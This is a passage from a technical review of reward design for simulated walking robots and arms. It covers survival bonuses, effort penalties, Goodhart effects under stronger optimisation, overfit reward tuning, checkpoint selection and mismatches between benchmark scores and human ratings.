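The default bonus of 1 did much better than a bonus of 0 or 5. With a bonus of 5, the robot learned to balance and never took a step. With no bonus, it fell forward, because finding even a basic gait was too difficult. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in these experiments, bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 are equivalent to penalties of 0, 100 and 500 points for falling. Three values are too few to show how wide the working range is, but 5 is above it.

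A robot can also gain by falling. Suppose an Ant thrashes its legs without moving forward and loses 1.3 points per step to the control cost. With a survival bonus of 1, its net loss is 0.3 points per step, so it would do better to end the episode immediately. Unless the bonus covers the penalties incurred early in training, the agent can increase its return by falling before it has learned to walk. The Walker2D reward also has penalties for control, collisions and joints near their limits. These may have contributed to the failure with no bonus, but the experiment didn't separate the causes.

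ARS learned to walk without a survival bonus, so a bonus of zero isn't always too small. Discounting may explain part of the difference between ARS and TD3. Without discounting, a Humanoid that moves at 2 metres per second and falls at step 200 loses 2,000 points of future distance reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, it loses at most 250. ARS doesn't discount, so a moving robot that falls gets a much lower return even when the reward has no separate term for staying upright. TD3 also learns from individual steps, while ARS compares whole episodes, and the two experiments used different simulators.

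In many animation and robotics projects, the policy sets target joint angles instead of torques, and a simple controller works out the torques needed to reach them. Reda and colleagues found that target angles make the standing trap worse, because the policy can stay upright by outputting the same angles at every step. Walker2D was the most affected of their robots. They avoided the problem without changing the survival weight by starting episodes from a wider variety of poses until the robot had learned a basic gait, then returning to the normal starting pose.

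### The survival weights that searches chose

If the default survival bonus is larger than a walking robot needs, tuning the reward weights to maximize distance should lower the bonus relative to the distance weight. The best weights in 2024 experiments by Dierkes and colleagues mostly follow this pattern. On Humanoid, the ratio of the survival weight to the distance weight fell from 4 to 0.30 with PPO and 0.39 with SAC. On Ant, it fell from 1 to 0.06 with SAC but stayed at 1 with PPO.

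The 2019 weights are harder to compare because Faust and colleagues call their tuned reward a "re-weighted standard reward", which could mean that the new weights replace the defaults or multiply them. The ratio is the same either way for Ant, whose default weights are both 1, but differs by a factor of four for Humanoid. The table gives both readings for agents tuned for distance.

| Weights | Humanoid, survival ÷ distance | Ant, survival ÷ distance |
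|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 search, PPO | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2024 search, SAC | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 2019 search, PPO | 0.24 if replaced, 0.96 if multiplied | 0.46 |
| 2019 search, SAC | 0.07 if replaced, 0.27 if multiplied | 0.06 |

Every Humanoid ratio is well below the default on either reading. The ratio also fell when Faust and colleagues searched for the highest default shaped return, which includes the full bonus of 5. The winning SAC agent had a ratio of 0.03 or 0.12, and the winning PPO agent 0.20 or 0.79. So even a designer who cared only about the default return would have reason to train on a smaller bonus, as Mania and colleagues did. Among the agents tuned for distance, the winning SAC agent for the two-legged Walker was an exception, with a ratio of about 1.

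The search ranges explain some of the drop. In the 2024 searches, both weights could go up to 10, which is twice Humanoid's default survival weight but eight times its default distance weight. If both weights were drawn at random from that range, their ratio would be below 1 half the time and below 0.4 a fifth of the time. The low Humanoid ratios are therefore only moderate evidence that the default bonus is too large. Ant's ratio of 0.06 with SAC is less likely to be due to the range alone, since only about 3% of random draws would be that low, and the 2019 search found almost the same value. However, each of these ratios comes from a single winning configuration.

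A trained runner has little need of the survival bonus, because it already loses future distance reward when it falls. For a Humanoid running at 6 metres per second, these losses can be measured in units of the distance reward for one step at 1 metre per second. Under the default weights and a discount factor of 0.97, a robot that falls loses 200 units of future distance reward and another 133 in bonuses. Under the best PPO configuration, with its tuned discount factor of 0.962, it loses 158 units of distance reward and only 8 in bonuses, so the distance reward still gives it a strong incentive to stay up.

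By contrast, a beginner that shuffles along at 0.2 metres per second loses about 7 units of distance and 133 of bonus when it falls under the default settings, so nearly all of its incentive to stay upright comes from the bonus. With the tuned settings, it loses only about 13 units in total. The agents in the 2024 experiments learned to run anyway, which suggests that even a small bonus can be enough for PPO and SAC on this robot. But the Walker2D result is a reason not to assume that the bonus could be zero.

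### Effort costs that stop an arm

A control cost can also favor inactivity, since a robot that doesn't move uses little effort. The searches on Ant and Humanoid give limited evidence on this because they did not fully sweep the force weight. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) varied an effort weight over a wide range on a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Researchers in human-computer interaction use such models to predict, before building a device, how people will handle it.

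In the main task, the arm faces four coloured buttons and has four seconds to press the one that matches a display. The reward at each step is

$$r = 8\,f_{\text{bonus}} - f_{\text{distance}} - w_{\text{effort}}\,f_{\text{effort}}$$

The bonus term is 1 when the arm presses the correct button and 0 otherwise, and the distance term grows with the gap between the fingertip and the button. Selder and colleagues tried effort weights from 0.05 to 20 with four definitions of effort. The simplest is the sum of the squared muscle commands. Another adds a penalty for changes in joint torque to that sum, and a third adds a penalty for joint acceleration instead. The fourth combines muscle commands, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and mechanical work.

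For some definitions of effort, success began to fall at a weight of about 2. Above 10, agents trained with any definition except the simplest either failed the task or pressed only the button nearest to the arm's starting position. That button takes the least effort to reach, so it is the last one worth pressing as the weight rises. A success rate averaged over all four buttons would show a partial failure, but not that the agent pressed only the nearest one.

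The definition of effort also affected how the arm failed. With a high penalty on changes in torque, the arm didn't move at all. A high penalty on joint acceleration left it raised but outstretched, and the simplest penalty made it bend and stop just below the buttons. The simplest penalty worked over the widest range of weights. A designer who has trouble finding a workable control-cost weight may therefore do better to change what the term measures.

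A very low effort weight didn't make the arm faster, and with weights below 0.2 the agents sometimes settled on awkward movements. One agent kept having trouble pressing the red button properly. So a moderate cost can help the task by ruling out clumsy solutions, much as a moderate survival bonus helps a robot learn to walk. But agents with no effort term also pressed nearly every button correctly, so Selder and colleagues recommend adding an effort term only if the movements are unstable without it.

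The effort term hurt performance most when the reward had no distance term. With only the effort term and the completion bonus, the arm didn't move in either the button task or a pointing task. Until the agent happens to press a button, its only reward signal is the penalty for moving, which it can reduce by keeping still. The distance term rewards it for moving closer to the target before its first success.

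The shape of the distance term matters as well as its weight. The effort sweep used an exponential form, (1 − e^(−10*d*))/10, where *d* is the distance in metres. Its slope is e^(−10*d*), so moving a centimetre closer from 30 centimetres away earns about a twentieth of the reward for the same movement beside the button. A modest effort penalty can outweigh that small reward. Selder and colleagues also tried plain distance, where every centimetre counts the same, and got success rates of at least 96% with all four definitions at the standard effort weight. The exponential form's flat slope far from the button probably explains some of the failures in the sweep.

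Repeated bonuses caused a problem similar to the one with Humanoid's survival bonus. In the button task, the agent receives the completion bonus once per trial. Without an effort term, it reached perfect accuracy at every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100, but larger weights slowed training, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. In a tracking task, where the fingertip must follow a moving sphere, the agent receives the bonus at every step the fingertip is inside the sphere. The agent tracked the sphere worse with a weight of 8 than with weights of 1 or less. Selder and colleagues suggest that the repeated bonus adds up to too large a share of the reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent trained on the tracking bonus alone followed the sphere accurately.

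### Tracking weights on a four-legged robot

On Humanoid, increasing the weight on the task itself often counters an excessive bonus or cost, since a larger distance weight makes standing still less attractive. But it can also raise the shaped return without improving performance on the task. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a project where this happened. A language model, Claude, did most of the tuning under human direction, over more than 70 training runs, for a simulated quadruped with 12 joints that had to follow commanded velocities over rough ground.

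The reward had one term for tracking the commanded linear velocity and another for tracking the turning rate. The external score was the velocity error, so lower was better.

| Linear and turning weights | Total shaped reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 and 3.5 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 8.0 and 4.0 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The total reward rose by 13% while the tracking error grew by 7%. Both tracking weights had increased by a seventh, and tracking made up most of the reward in the first run, so nearly all of the rise comes from the larger weights. Multiplying the whole first total by 8/7 gives 175.3, slightly more than the robot earned in the second run. The agent therefore did not find a way to earn more reward by tracking badly.

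The decline itself is less certain. Khandelwal and Gupta count five repeats of the better configuration, but the rerun they list matches the original's reward and error to every printed digit. The repeats may have shared a random seed, in which case they are little help in estimating how much the error varies by chance. The paper also gives two different errors, 0.27 and about 0.32, for the first runs with weights of 7.0 and 3.5. The comparison is good evidence that the total reward was misleading, but weak evidence that a tracking weight of 8 is too high.

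If the larger weights did harm tracking, they may have done so by making the stability penalties relatively weaker. Earlier in the project, stronger penalties for the wrong body height and for tilting had reduced the velocity error, although neither measures velocity. A robot with a steady body can follow commands more accurately. A reward for a regular gait also helped most at a moderate weight, with larger errors both above and below 0.5.

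The right size for a penalty depended on the rest of the reward. In one early run with penalties of −10 on both height and tilt and −0.1 on contact force, the robot's body hit the ground in every episode, and the total reward ended at −0.85. The best later runs kept the −10 penalties but used higher tracking weights and a much smaller contact penalty. When penalties outweigh all the reward a policy can earn early in training, falling early limits the total penalty, though the project didn't test whether this caused the early run's failure.

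A policy in this project also stood still. Claude trained a second type of policy, HIM, which is based on a published method for legged robots, with the same reward weights and terrain as the ordinary PPO policy. Both types usually survived to the end of the episode, but the PPO policy walked, with a velocity error below 0.3, while the HIM policy stood still, with an error that stayed above 1.4. Khandelwal and Gupta caution that this result applies only to their version of HIM. The weights alone therefore did not determine whether the robot walked, and the survival rate did not reveal the difference.

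## How longer or stronger optimisation under fixed weights can lower the external score

In Khandelwal and Gupta's project, one policy walked and another stood still under the same reward weights, so the result also depends on how the algorithm optimises the reward.

When the reward weights are fixed, training for longer or using a larger network or a more efficient algorithm tends to raise the shaped return. With SAC, a higher reward scale also tends to raise it. The external score may rise along with the shaped return, or rise for a while and then fall.

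### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why further optimisation can lower the external score. They plot each policy as a point given by its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and the points between the corners are policies that choose some actions at random.

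Because the return is a dot product, every reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's return grows as its point moves in that direction. Some parts of a reward, such as potential-based terms, don't affect how policies rank, so Karwowski and colleagues remove them first. The angle between what remains of two rewards measures how much they differ, and at 0 degrees both rewards rank all policies identically.

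An optimiser that starts inside the polytope can move in any direction, so it moves straight in the direction of the shaped reward. If the angle between that direction and the external score's is less than 90 degrees, the external score rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has dropped to zero. The path then turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the shaped return. This new direction can lower the external score.

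The path may meet many faces, and the risk grows along the way. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on the steepest path, the shaped return gained per unit of movement never increases. Late in training, the path can run almost at right angles to the shaped reward, which makes a step more likely to go against a goal that points in a different direction. They expect most learning algorithms to roughly follow the steepest path, but don't prove it.

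### A robot with three actions

An invented robot with one state and three actions has a polytope simple enough to draw. At each of 1,000 steps, the robot strides, stands or lies down. Lying down earns nothing, and standing earns a survival bonus of 3. Striding earns the same bonus plus 2 for speed, minus a control cost of 3, for a total of 2. The external score is the number of striding steps. The counts of the three actions add up to 1,000, so the possible counts form a triangle whose corners are the policies of always striding, always standing and always lying down.

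An untrained policy chooses at random, so it spends a third of its steps on each action. Subtracting the average of the three rewards, 5/3, from each one gives the direction in which reward rises fastest, which is 1/3 for striding, 4/3 for standing and −5/3 for lying. For every step added to striding, four are therefore added to standing and five are taken from lying.

| Stage | Striding | Standing | Lying | Shaped return |
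|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 333 | 333 | 333 | 1,667 |
| No lying left | 400 | 600 | 0 | 2,600 |
| Fully optimised | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Both scores rise until the robot no longer lies down. After that, it can increase the shaped return only by replacing striding steps, worth 2 each, with standing steps, worth 3 each. The shaped return rises by another 400, and the robot ends up standing still.

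In this triangle, full optimisation leads to the wrong corner whenever the angle between the shaped reward and the external score is more than 60 degrees, and here it is 79 degrees. Halving the control cost makes a striding step worth 3.5 and reduces the angle to 52 degrees. The path then reaches the edge of the triangle at 538 striding steps and turns the other way, towards 1,000 steps. Early in training, robots trained with the original and halved control costs would look fairly similar, since both stride more as they learn to stop lying down.

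### A rule for when to stop

The theorem by Karwowski and colleagues is for a designer who doesn't know the true reward but can say that its angle to the shaped reward is at most θ. Let A be the current policy and B the next one in training. Some true reward within that angle ranks A above B exactly when

$$\frac{J_1(B) - J_1(A)}{\lVert F^{B} - F^{A}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

Here *J*₁ is the shaped return and *F* is the occupancy measure. *R*₁ is the shaped reward as a vector, without the parts that can't affect the ranking, and the double bars stand for length. The left side is the gain in shaped return per unit of change in behaviour. A large change in behaviour for a small gain could be harmful.

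The rule stops training at the first policy whose next step satisfies this inequality. If the gain per unit of change keeps falling during training, as it does on the steepest path, this policy has the highest worst-case return of any policy on the path. A policy's worst-case return is its lowest return under any true reward of a given size within the angle.

For the three-action robot, *R*₁ has a length of 2.16 and the sine of 79 degrees is 0.98, so the threshold is 2.16 × 0.98 = 2.12. The first stretch of training gains 2.16 per unit of movement, which is just above the threshold, so training continues. The second gains 0.71, so the rule stops training at 400 striding steps, right before the decline.

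However, the rule can stop training too early. With the halved control cost, the threshold is again 2.12 and the second stretch gains 0.35. The rule stops at 538 striding steps, although further training would have reached 1,000. It uses only the size of the angle, so it can't distinguish a turn towards the goal from a turn away from it.

### How often the true return fell, and what stopping cost

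Karwowski and colleagues tested the effect in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random transition tables. In each run they drew two random rewards and treated one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at various distances from the true reward. They controlled the optimisation pressure mainly by changing the size of a bonus for random actions, and solved each problem almost exactly instead of training a neural network. SAC makes the same trade-off between reward and randomness. Raising the reward scale doesn't change how policies rank by return, but it could therefore push a SAC policy past the point where its external score peaks.

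The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Most of the falls were small, but they tended to be larger when the proxy was farther from the true reward (a correlation of 0.29) and very slightly larger when the discount factor was closer to 1 (0.07). The number of states made no significant difference. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% figure is a poor guide to how often a reward designed for a robot would fail in this way.

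Given the correct angle, early stopping prevented every fall in true return during optimisation. But it also gave up a lot of true return, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random worlds to 44% in a grid with a cliff along one side. The median loss in the random worlds was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs caused the higher average. In the cliff grid, the median loss was over 42%. In every type of world, early stopping raised the final true return in at most about a quarter of runs.

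The rule would be hard to use on Ant or Humanoid because it needs the occupancy measure, which a designer would have to estimate from many episodes. The guarantee also no longer holds if the assumed angle is too small. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces early stopping with training the policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. A designer who can measure distance can more simply save the policy at intervals and keep the one that travels farthest.

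### A limit on how far Humanoid's scores can part

Optimisation can remain useful even when it is very strong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results on the extreme case, in which the optimiser considers only policies with the highest proxy scores. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme values of the gap between the proxy and the goal, a very high proxy score usually reflects real success.

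Humanoid's default reward limits the gap in one direction. The survival bonus can't exceed 5,000 in an episode, and the control cost only subtracts, so the distance *D* must satisfy

$$D \ge \frac{J_{\text{default}} - 5{,}000}{1.25}$$

A default return of 12,000 requires a distance of at least 5,600, however the robot achieves it. A return below 5,000 guarantees no minimum distance, because a robot earns about that much by standing still. Under these weights, optimisation can therefore leave a policy stuck at a low distance while the return is still modest, but it can't raise the return to 12,000 with a robot that hardly moves. This bound may partly explain why the two scores agreed so well on Humanoid in the experiments by Dierkes and colleagues.

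### Nine misspecified rewards in four other tasks

Karwowski and colleagues used problems small enough to solve almost exactly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had earlier trained neural networks on four larger tasks. These were driving autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid, where the player flies a plane along a river. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and scored the trained policies on the true reward.

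| Task | Flaw in the training reward | Type of flaw | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost too small | Weight | No | No |
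| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The main experiments varied the networks' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward, typically while earning more of the reward they trained on. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

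In the clearest example, a car has to merge onto a highway. The designer wants short commutes, but the training reward is the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average because the many cars on the highway kept their speed, but the passengers on the ramp couldn't complete their commute. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low but did serious political damage that the training reward left out.

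Other measures of optimisation strength gave similar results, though Pan and colleagues tried each on only one task. Finer control of a car's acceleration left the training reward about the same and lowered the true one. More accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, when the training reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose early in training and then fell. That training reward isn't among the five failures in the table, because larger networks did not make it fail.

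Only one of the four rewards with a wrong weight failed as the networks grew, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured the right thing in the wrong place. This suggests that a reward with the right terms in the wrong proportions is less dangerous than one with a wrong or missing term, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the failures happened only where the two rewards were poorly correlated. They ran 30 episodes with each policy and measured the correlation between the two rewards. It was positive in nearly all cases, including some where the true reward fell as the networks grew. It was somewhat lower for trained policies than for policies from early in training, but still high. A designer who sees that a robot's high-return episodes are also its longest runs can therefore infer something about the current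 policy, but not much about the policy that further training will produce.

The sudden shifts are hard to predict because the trend beforehand may look fine. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, but every detector they tested performed poorly on at least one task.

### Evidence from walking and running robots

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this design on a legged robot, fixing the reward weights and varying network size or training time. The closest evidence comes from experiments that kept the reward the same and changed the learning algorithm.

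*FastTD3* (2025) introduces a faster version of TD3, the off-policy algorithm that Reda and colleagues used on Walker2D. PPO and FastTD3 trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on the same reward, which earlier developers had probably tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural walk, while FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalty terms made FastTD3's gait smoother. Weights that work well with one algorithm can permit bad behaviour when another is used. Stronger optimisation may not be the cause, since the two algorithms also explore differently.

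*Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) reports the opposite result for a sprinting humanoid. The off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC reached a higher return than PPO on the same reward, and the robot also ran faster. It covered about 100 metres in 10 seconds with either of them, compared with about 60 metres with PPO, which produced a gait with shorter strides.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes how the details of a reward can leave room for such drift. One simulated humanoid was trained with PPO to follow speed commands. Its reward for matching the command was exp(−*v*²/0.25), where *v* is the error in metres per second. A robot told to stand still therefore gets 85% of this reward even if it creeps forward at 0.2 metres per second. The curve is flat at zero error, so very slow creeping loses almost no reward, and any small advantage, such as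 easier balance, is enough to outweigh the loss. The robot crept forward on every command to stop. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, which has a slope even at zero, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

At one stage the same robot had no penalty for twisting at the waist, and its waist sat at the joint's 45-degree limit on every step. This resembles a path that runs along a face of the polytope, since nothing in the reward opposed the twist and only the joint limit stopped it. In training, the twisted robot fell in 2.8% of episodes and the corrected version in 5.3%, so a choice based on fall rate would have selected the twisted robot. The twisted robot also earned a higher reward, 27.4 compared with 25.7, but the two totals include different terms and aren't comparable. Bora did not vary the amount of training, so neither case shows when the problem appeared.

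### Keeping the checkpoint with the highest own return

After these failures, it may seem surprising that the shaped return can help choose among checkpoints from a single training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* saved the policy at up to 20 evenly spaced points during training. The usual practice is to evaluate the last checkpoint. Evaluating instead the one with the highest return under the reward it trained on was one of the few design choices that clearly helped in the paper's tests.

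The test covered six robot-arm tasks and three small MuJoCo tasks, Hopper, Reacher and Swimmer, with five random seeds for each condition. The appendix measures the benefit as Glass's Δ, the change in benchmark score divided by the standard deviation of the baseline methods on the same task. The paper plots Δ but doesn't give its numerical values. The only numbers it gives related to this benefit come from the development of ERA-U, one of BIRD's two new methods. The last revision of ERA-U introduced the checkpoint rule, and ERA-U's lead in success rate over the method it started from grew from 0.01 to 0.21 on four tasks. But that revision also increased training from 13.5 to 40 million steps and switched off early stopping, so the rule's share of the gain is unknown.

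The rule probably works because training is uneven. If training ends during a temporary dip, the policy's shaped return and task performance are both lower than they were earlier, and going back to the checkpoint with the highest return recovers the better policy. However, the rule does not protect against drift, which happens while the shaped return is rising. If the return is still rising when training ends, the peak is the last checkpoint and the rule changes nothing. For the three-action robot, it would select the policy that stands still for all 1,000 steps.

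BIRD also kept the optimisation pressure low on these nine tasks, training each policy for a million steps using PPO with a software library's default settings. The researchers chose this set-up because a stronger learner solves several of the arm tasks under almost any reasonable reward. A policy that is still learning the basics is likely to be in the early part of training, where both scores rise together.

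BIRD used a policy's return only to choose among checkpoints from the same run, where the reward is fixed. To choose between candidate rewards, the methods relied on a common score or a vision-language model's rating. This distinction mattered in Khandelwal and Gupta's quadruped project. In their main training curves, the velocity error fell as the reward rose, so the return was a good guide to progress. But when they compared finished runs, the one with larger tracking weights had a higher total reward and a larger error.

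Even within one run, the return can be a poor guide if success depends on a brief event. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, trained a humanoid to stand on one leg. A single hop or a touch of the other foot spoils the stance, but it may barely change a return that sums many small terms over the roughly 250 steps of a motion. They chose their checkpoint with a separate test that measured only the physical outcome on 90 motions. On another 90 motions not used for the choice, the selected policy held a clean stance in 89.

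## When the external score or the tuning procedure misleads

Zhou and colleagues tested their one-legged robot on motions they hadn't used to choose the policy, because a policy chosen on one set of motions may suit only that set. Reward weights carry the same risk, because a search finds them with one learning algorithm, a few random seeds and one simulated environment, and they may work badly with others. Even weights that work well elsewhere can produce the wrong behaviour if the external score leaves out something the designer cares about.

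### Trial and error as common practice

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Eight of the research groups explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question outside driving and found that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

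Knox and colleagues suspect that this tuning process overfits. The designer tunes the reward with one algorithm and fairly short training runs, then often trains the final policy for longer, and the longer training can lower the external score. A tuned reward also biases comparisons between algorithms. If someone tunes Humanoid's weights with SAC and then finds that PPO does worse on them, the difference may be due more to the weights than to PPO.

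They do not object to tuning a shaping term when the designer states the true objective separately and does not change it. An outer-loop search that changes the weights but keeps the external score fixed meets that condition. Booth and colleagues similarly advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a hyperparameter of the learning algorithm.

### Rewards that work with only one algorithm

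Booth and colleagues borrow their definition of overfitting from supervised learning. Let *M*(*r*, *D*) be the average external score of policies trained on reward *r* in a set of learning contexts *D*, where a context is an algorithm with its hyperparameters and environment. A reward *r*₁, tuned in the contexts *D*₁, is overfit if some other reward *r*₂ exists such that

$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad\text{but}\quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

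where *D* is the wider set of contexts.

They tested for this in a small gridworld adapted from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The external score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The shaped reward consists of four numbers, one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

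In the first experiment, the researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten agents per reward, and changed either the discount factor or the learning rate. They ranked the rewards by the external score summed over all of training, which favours fast learning as well as a good final policy. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, roughly the share of reward pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. τ was between 0.04 and 0.12. At 0.12, about 56% of pairs are in the same order under both settings, compared with 50% by chance.

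One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeats, agents trained on it averaged about 94,000 fed steps out of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99. A likely reason is the initial Q-values. If they start at zero, rarely tried actions look better than familiar ones until the estimates have fallen far enough. With a reward of −1 per step, the estimates can fall to about −5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 at 0.99, which takes much longer.

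The second experiment compared PPO, A2C (another on-policy method), Q-learning, and DDQN on 107 rewards. The rankings from PPO and A2C had a correlation of 0.25, and those from PPO and Q-learning 0.13. The correlations for the other four pairs were between −0.08 and −0.01, even for Q-learning and DDQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network.

These correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Each ranking is based on ten runs per reward, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero, so even two rankings from the same algorithm would not match perfectly. The experiments also cover only one gridworld. On Humanoid, Faust and colleagues found different ratios of weights for SAC and PPO in their searches, but that doesn't mean either algorithm would have failed with the other's weights.

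Weights that work only with SAC are fine for someone who will only ever use SAC. They cause trouble when somebody reuses them with another algorithm or publishes them as a benchmark for other algorithms.

In the gridworld, the plain external score was often hard to beat. It was the best of the 107 rewards for PPO and A2C. For Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not, which is the plain score rescaled and with a constant added. If an algorithm can learn from the external score at all, a search should include that score among the candidates.

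### What new seeds and environments can detect

A search that keeps the best of many noisy results will overstate how good the winner is. Suppose 100 sets of weights all lead to the same average distance of 5,000, with a standard deviation of 400 between training runs. The best of 100 single runs will reach about 6,000. Averaging three seeds for each set of weights lowers the best result only to about 5,580. Retraining the winner with new seeds, as Dierkes and colleagues did, brings the figure back to around 5,000.

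In the gridworld experiments, for example, one of the 107 rewards averaged 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and only 107 with A2C, over ten runs each. Booth and colleagues chose it for this large gap and ran it 30 more times with both algorithms. The averages moved to about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The algorithms did differ, but luck had probably inflated the difference.

The designer has to change the environment to find out whether weights suit only one environment, because new seeds can't show this. A user study in the same gridworld shows how much this can matter. The 30 participants, 29 students and one postdoctoral researcher, each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its hyperparameters and a reward. The positions of the food and water changed with every new agent, and the reward had to work for all the positions. Booth and colleagues then computed a near-optimal policy for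 each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as a policy optimised for the external score itself. 83% of the rewards passed with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed with them as far apart as possible.

One participant's reward gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns just under 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, walking back and forth to eat and drink earns about 0.7 per step by a rough calculation, so the agent does that instead. If the food is nine steps away, the trips earn only about 0.4, because thirst sets in after ten steps on average and the agent often has to turn back before it has eaten. The best policy is then to stay at the water and go hungry. Similarly, a Humanoid with a large survival bonus may do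 best by standing still.

Most participants (83%) described choosing rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Nearly all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

The researchers also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfit their reward to an algorithm. The 22 had all tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layout. This figure is weaker evidence because the threshold for overfitting was low. A reward counted as overfit if an alternative the participant had tried beat it by 20,000 fed steps with any one of three standard algorithms, even one the participant had not chosen. Over 5,000 training episodes, that is a difference of four steps per 200-step episode. Some gaps were much larger, though. One participant rejected a reward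 that averaged 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

A held-out test works only while it isn't used to choose the weights. If a designer keeps adjusting the weights until the robot passes on a new floor, that floor has become part of the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked for this problem with its own methods, ERA-S and ERA-U. The researchers had used seven of the 21 tasks during development, so they recomputed the rankings without them, and the two methods still came first and second.

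No number of new seeds or environments will expose a fault in the external score, since the same faulty score grades every test.

### High scores that human raters rejected

An external score is itself a proxy. On Humanoid Standup, for example, a robot that rose to a crouch and stayed there scored well on height. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) examined how well benchmark scores match human judgement. Two of its researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They used five-point scales to rate whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows both averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

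| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robotic care) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A low correlation between human ratings and the score can come from errors by the raters as well as flaws in the score. The Gym MuJoCo tasks, which don't include Ant or Humanoid, mostly depend on distance or speed, and people find speed hard to judge from a video. In Assistax, where a robot arm helps a patient with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch, the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target, and their ratings were more generous than the score.

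Ratings were much harsher on HumanoidBench, averaging 0.10. Most clips were therefore near the bottom of the scale, which left little variation for any score to correlate with. The score there was also the benchmark's own shaped reward, so the figure of 0.26 is weak evidence about distance as an external score.

On the walking and crawling tasks, nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Training can produce odd gaits by accident, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the reward itself allows such behaviour. Scoring by net distance would give the rocking robot almost nothing, but the robot that hops along the track facing backwards would still get full credit.

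Results were usually better than this. Of the 75 clips across the four benchmarks that raters scored high for completion, they scored only 11 (15%) low for naturalness.

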